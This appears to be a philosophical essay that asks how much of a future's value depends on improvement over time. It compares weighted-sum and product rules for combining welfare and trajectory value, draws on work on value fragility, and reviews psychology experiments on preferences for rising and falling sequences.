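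## How much of the future's value depends on change?

An optimizer gives up welfare for the sake of growth if it withholds a cure for cancer so that doctors can discover it themselves. Whether that could ever be right depends on how much growth is worth. If Velleman, Kamm and Glasgow are right that the course of a life or a history matters in itself, a flat or repeating future might lack a small part or nearly all of what makes a history good.

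### What a momentary optimizer would leave

A flat future would still have some trajectory value, because history as a whole would include one large rise from today's level. This rise is less certain to be gradual, since the optimizer chooses a slow rise only where a faster one would reduce welfare.

Improvement that people earn through their own effort is even more at risk. On Kauppinen's account, success adds more to a life the more it results from the person's own abilities. He imagines a rice farmer who does nothing but put out a sack of grain. Ducks spread the grain over the paddy, a neighbor's cows fertilize it and the rain waters it, so the harvest adds little to the value of the farmer's story. A powerful optimizer could likewise give everyone good results with little effort on their part. It would leave people some work if working made their days better, but not so that they would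 deserve the results.

People may be able to share in progress they did nothing to bring about. Kauppinen discusses a case from Elizabeth Harman in which one gay man lives through a change from exclusion to acceptance and another lives through the reverse. The first man's life seems better, even if he played no part in the change. Kauppinen tentatively suggests that someone who identifies with a group shares in the group's success. If so, a citizen could share in her civilization's achievements without contributing to them. But if the optimizer did all the work, the civilization would have no achievements of its own for her to share in.

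Success can redeem earlier hardship only if there was some hardship. An optimizer would prevent most future hardship, and it is hard to see this as a loss. Kauppinen himself says that people are better off without episodes of failure, other things being equal, even if unbroken success makes a dull story.

Past hardship is different, because later events can still redeem it or make it pointless. Kauppinen imagines a man whose life matches Martin Luther King's until 1966, when he sells his name to advertisers and opens a theme park that undermines what the civil rights movement had achieved. His last three years are somewhat better than King's, but Kauppinen thinks his life as a whole is worse. Leaving aside effects on other people, an optimizer of momentary welfare would choose the life with the theme park over King's.

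Even in a civilization that never improved, there could always be new people growing and learning, because every child starts out knowing almost nothing. This growth needn't reduce momentary welfare, since a child can be as happy as an adult. But the optimizer would have other options, such as keeping the same people alive indefinitely or creating new ones fully grown. If either produced slightly more welfare from the same resources, the optimizer would stop creating children.

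Maximizing momentary welfare guarantees only the initial rise in welfare. The other goods remain only where they happen to raise welfare at the time, or at least don't lower it.

### Adding and multiplying

Before we can say that a flat future keeps 80 percent of the value of the best one, we need to define the percentage. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, defines such percentages using gambles. Extinction has a value of 0, and the best future that humanity could realistically achieve has a value of 1. A future has a value of 0.8 if a guarantee of it is as good as a gamble with an 80 percent chance of the best future and a 20 percent chance of extinction.

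Let M be momentary welfare and T be trajectory value, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the optimizer achieves M = 1. The table shows how much of the best future's value remains under three ways of combining M and T.

| Trajectory value T | Weighted sum: 0.8M + 0.2T | Product: M × T | Weighted product: M^0.8 × T^0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 80.2% | 1% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 10% | 63% |
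| 0.5 | 90% | 50% | 87% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Trajectory is valuable in itself under all three rules, but the rules differ greatly in how much a future loses without it. A blissful future with no trajectory value loses a fifth of its worth under a weighted sum, but is no better than extinction under a plain product.

The weighted product gives a very different answer for T = 0.01 than for T = 0, so it matters whether the initial rise counts for anything. If a large rise at any point in history is worth something, T might be 0.1 or more. If T instead measures the fraction of history people spend improving, ten years of improvement in a million years gives a T of 0.00001, and the weighted product leaves 10 percent of the value.

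The result also depends on which trajectory counts as zero. Decline is presumably worse than a flat future. If T is 0 for the steepest decline and 1 for the best improvement, a flat future might be near 0.5. It would then keep half its value under the product and 87 percent under the weighted product. Letting T be negative for declines wouldn't help, because the product of two negative numbers is positive, so a miserable future that kept getting worse would count as good.

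One way to judge these rules is by how much welfare we would give up by following them. Suppose one future is flat, with M = 1 and T = 0.01, and a second has perfect trajectory value but lower welfare. Under the weighted sum, the second future is better only if it keeps at least 75 percent of the welfare. Under the weighted product, it is better if it keeps anything above 32 percent, and under the plain product, anything above 1 percent. Few people would accept a history with a hundredth of the possible welfare just because its direction was ideal, so the plain product seems hard to believe.

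Whether a steady climb over the whole of history is better than the flat future also depends on the rule. For a climb from 1 to 10, M is 0.55. If the climb counts as T = 1, it scores 0.64 under the weighted sum, below the flat future's 0.80, and 0.62 under the weighted product, above the flat future's 0.40.

### Does one missing value ruin the future?

Yudkowsky claims that a future can lose almost all its worth by lacking one part of human value. This fits a view on which the parts multiply better than one on which they add. Forethought offers a toy model of why the claim might be true. In it, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, and each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth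 only 0.034, while one in a thousand reaches about 0.48.

The essay illustrates this with six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021 because the third factor is close to zero. Their geometric mean, which is a weighted product with equal weights, is 0.53.

The product and the geometric mean rank guaranteed futures in the same order, because one is a power of the other, so they differ only about gambles. If the product is right, a 3 percent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of the future just described. If the geometric mean is right, the chance would have to be above 53 percent. So the claim that a missing value ruins everything is partly a claim about which risks of extinction would be worth taking to get that value back. Someone can believe that a growing civilization is better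 than a flat one and still be horrified by the 3 percent gamble.

Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplying with the example of people whose lives go well in every way except that they have chronic pain or severe depression. Their well-being may be closer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives. This is plausible, but pain and depression also spoil friendships, work and meals. A lack of growth can't spoil these here, because we have stipulated that momentary welfare is at its maximum. The example shows that the goods within a moment depend on one another, and a good measure of M would already include that dependence.

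The closest the essay comes to describing a flat future is a world full of "happiness machines", which are in bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. On a theory that counts several objective goods, such a world might lose almost everything of value. But it lacks so much besides growth that we can't use it to judge how much growth alone is worth. Yudkowsky's example of an endlessly replayed experience has the same problem. The essay also points out the opposite danger, that if only conscious experience matters, lives full of striving and achievement might waste resources that could have supported happiness machines.

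Another part of the argument counts against trajectory value, at least on the largest scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most plausible views without an upper limit on value are roughly linear in resources, so that twice the resources can produce twice the value. On these views, value can be added up across separate regions of space and time if the regions are large enough. The best future then contains as many copies as possible of whatever arrangement produces the most value per unit of resources. That could be a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, or a planet whose history spans an epoch. Each copy of the planet may contain plenty of growth, but the order of the copies makes no difference. A linear view can therefore imply that only a very specific kind of future would be great, while still allowing that future to be repetitive.

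Views with an upper limit on value are demanding in a different way if they add up good things and bad things separately. On such a view, a civilization spread across 10²² stars could lose more than half its value because one part in 10²² of it was bad. Allowing new hardship in order to redeem it later would then be reckless.

Carlsmith's analysis of value fragility suggests a further reason for caution. He takes value fragility to be the claim that if two sets of values differ slightly, optimizing intensely for one produces a future that is nearly worthless by the standards of the other. He worries that people judge this claim by imagining machines that want only paperclips, whose values are very different from ours.

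Someone who values only momentary welfare and someone who also values improvement both want people to be healthy, happy and free from pain. The first would give the endless climb 55 percent of the highest possible score, because that is how much welfare it contains. The second would give the flat future about 80 percent under the weighted sum, 40 percent under the weighted product and 1 percent under the plain product, again with T at 0.01. Even extreme optimization for one view would therefore achieve much of what the other values, unless the plain product is right.

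Defenders of fragility can reply that it is easy to underestimate what a pleasant future lacks. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to how people expect one more success to make their lives nearly perfect, then find that they want something else. They add that a future could lose most of its potential value without making anyone discontented, particularly if people could engineer their own preferences. If everyone in a flat future were satisfied with it, that would therefore be poor evidence that nothing was missing, though it would also be no evidence that growth in particular was missing.

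A future with only a small share of the best possible value can still be very good. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says it would be a mistake to picture a future with one hundred-thousandth of the best value as barren or hollow. Our own world, even without its harm and pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that is possible. Yudkowsky's replayed experience is supposed to be close to worthless in absolute terms, which is a much stronger claim than that it falls far short of the best.

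Someone unsure which rule is right could average the values they give. With equal confidence in all three rules and T at 0.01, the flat future has an average value of about 0.40. However, this average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on every view, and Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that such assumptions are arbitrary and can change which option looks best.

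### Choosing between rising and falling sequences

Psychologists and economists have tested how much people care whether things get better or worse over time. A worker who can save money should prefer to get the larger salaries first, if the total is the same. Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991) surveyed people about their salary preferences in *Do Workers Prefer Increasing Wage Profiles?* *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 2008) reports that 83 percent preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000.

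The preference extends beyond money. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked 48 museum visitors in Chicago to schedule one weekend with friends and one with an irritating aunt who cooked badly. When the weekends were consecutive, 90 percent chose to see the aunt first. When one was this weekend and the other was six months away, only 52 percent did. When both were six months away but consecutive, 83 percent did.

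People seem to want improvement mainly when they think of events as belonging together. Loewenstein and Prelec found this pattern among 82 Harvard undergraduates who preferred a fancy French restaurant to a Greek one. When offered only the French dinner, 80 percent wanted it in one month rather than two, but when offered both dinners a month apart, 57 percent put the French one last. If a gap of six months between two weekends is enough to weaken the preference for improvement, it is unclear how strong that preference would be for events a thousand years apart.

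In a more detailed study, 52 people rated 30 ways of ordering five weekends, of which one was very enjoyable, two were moderately enjoyable and two were boring. The order that steadily improved averaged 6.1 out of 10, and its reverse averaged 3.3. But the highest-rated order, at 7.3, was moderate, boring, moderate, boring, very enjoyable. People apparently wanted the good weekends spread out, with the best one at the end.

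Loewenstein and Prelec describe these two wishes with a model. At each point, let d be the enjoyment a person would have had by then if it were spread evenly, minus what she has actually had. A positive d means the better part is still to come. The value of a sequence is then

total enjoyment + β × (sum of the d's) + σ × (sum of their sizes, ignoring signs)

A positive β means she likes improvement, and a negative σ means she likes an even spread. If the three kinds of weekend are worth 0, 1 and 2, the d's add up to 5 for the steady rise and −5 for its reverse. Fitted to each person separately, β was positive for 40 of the 52 people and σ was negative for 35. Predicted and actual ratings had an average correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.38 for a standard discounting model. In a second study, with 57 people, about 80 percent favored improvement.

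This model adds improvement to total enjoyment, as the weighted sum does. But the results are not evidence for adding rather than multiplying, because all 30 arrangements had the same total. The results also can't show how much improvement is worth, because each person had to rate her favorite arrangement 10 and her least favorite 1, however little she cared about the difference.

### When people have to pay for improvement

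Frederick and Loewenstein suspected that asking people to choose between a rising and a falling sequence makes them focus on direction, so they tried other methods. In one study, 100 people waiting for possible jury duty spread 30 movies, massages or severe headaches over eight years. Across the three kinds of event, 47 percent of the schedules were roughly flat, 26 percent improved and 27 percent declined. Among 90 students who spread 20 events over five years, half the schedules were flat, and improving and declining ones were again equally common.

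The preference also disappeared when students put a price on the sequences. Of 131 students, 73 percent preferred an experiment whose three tasks went from an electric shock to counting words over one with the reverse order. But students who named the payment they would need for just one of the orders asked for about the same amount whichever order they priced. When another 150 students priced both orders, 65 percent demanded equal payment. The preference could be real but too weak to be worth paying for, or it could come from the usual way of asking about it.

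Frederick and Loewenstein also describe a 1999 experiment by Christopher Hsee that compared an improving series of four dinners with a worsening series that was worth more in total. The improving series rose in price from $20 to $27, $38 and $50, and the worsening one fell from $50 to $42, $33 and $20. The falling series was worth $10 more, or about 7 percent of its total. Sixty-eight percent of people predicted that the rising series would be the better experience, but 51 percent chose the falling one. So about half were willing to give up 7 percent of the total price for a series that improved. This is the most relevant figure here for how much improvement is worth, but it is about dinners, and a dinner that costs 7 percent more is not necessarily 7 percent better.

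Other experiments concern whole lives. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) report three studies in which the end of a life strongly affected how desirable participants thought it was. Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above the same life with some mildly pleasant years added, which the researchers call the James Dean effect. They also rated a terrible life as better when it had extra years that were still bad, but less so, which the researchers call the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect.

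These ratings can't be a guide to the total value of a life. Thirty years at a welfare level of 9 add up to 270, and five more years at 6 raise that to 300. A person at her peak would presumably choose those five years over dying. Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, found that events after someone's death also change how people rate the quality and happiness of her life. Velleman might welcome the effect on quality, since later events can change what a life amounted to. The effect on happiness looks more like a mistake, because nothing that happens after she dies can make her days happier.

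### What the preferences might be about

Skeptics can explain these results without supposing that improvement is good in itself. Diener and colleagues found that people neglect duration, and someone who ignores how long a life lasts is not comparing total welfare. People may also expect to adapt to each salary, so that raises would feel good and cuts would hurt, but those feelings are already part of momentary welfare. Frederick and Loewenstein add that people may imagine the trend continuing. If they hear 2, 3, 4 and think of 5, the rising sequence they imagine also has a higher total.

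People may even mispredict how a sequence will make them feel. Frederick and Loewenstein cite an experiment by Novemsky and Ratner in which people who ate two jellybeans in a row expected contrast with the first to affect their enjoyment of the second, but it didn't. If people choose rising sequences because they expect contrast effects that don't occur, their choices are poor evidence even about momentary welfare.

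Duration neglect can't explain all of this. The two salaries lasted equally long, as did the 30 arrangements of weekends, and people still preferred improvement. A simple dislike of losses doesn't fit all the ratings either. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid a worse weekend after a better one should have liked the steady rise most, because it contains no falls, but the favorite arrangement contains two. Loewenstein and Prelec conclude that people respond to the pattern as a whole and not just to the changes from one weekend to the next.

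This reply only partly succeeds. People enjoy looking forward to the best weekend, which could explain why they want it last. But none of the experiments used cases like Dorsey's, which stipulate that nobody notices or cares about the direction of her life. Explaining why people have a preference also doesn't settle whether the preference is mistaken. For example, pain is harmful even though evolution explains why people fear it.

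### What would settle the question

A better experiment would describe lives in terms of welfare instead of money or dinners, and state that the welfare levels already include the effects of hope, memory and adaptation. It would then ask how much total welfare people would give up for a life that improved over time. Someone who would give up 2 percent and someone who would give up 60 percent both prefer the improving life, but they disagree greatly about how much weight an objective should give to improvement.

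The same experiment could test whether people add or multiply M and T. Under the weighted sum, going from T = 0 to T = 1 adds 0.2, however good people's lives are. Under the plain product, it adds 1 when M is 1 but only 0.5 when M is 0.5. Loewenstein and Prelec's second study came close to testing this with matched sets of weekends that had the same patterns of improvement, one set richer in enjoyable weekends than the other. But people rated each set on its own scale from 1 to 10, so nobody can tell whether improvement mattered more to them in the richer set.

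Researchers should also offer gambles between extinction and the best future, since the percentages are defined by such gambles. If people who say that growth is essential would still take a guaranteed flat future over a 90 percent chance of a growing one and a 10 percent chance of extinction, they value the flat future at more than 90 percent of the growing one. The researchers would also need to use several methods, because a preference that appears when people choose between options but not when they price them doesn't yield a single exchange rate.

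Even consistent answers would only show what people value, which may differ from what is valuable. Feldman could say that everyone makes the same mistake, though he would have to explain why it persisted after the experimenters had ruled out hope, memory and adaptation. The answers would also be about single lives. Someone might give up a tenth of her own welfare to have a life that improved, but in a history that improves over thousands of years, the people who give up welfare are not the ones alive when it is highest.
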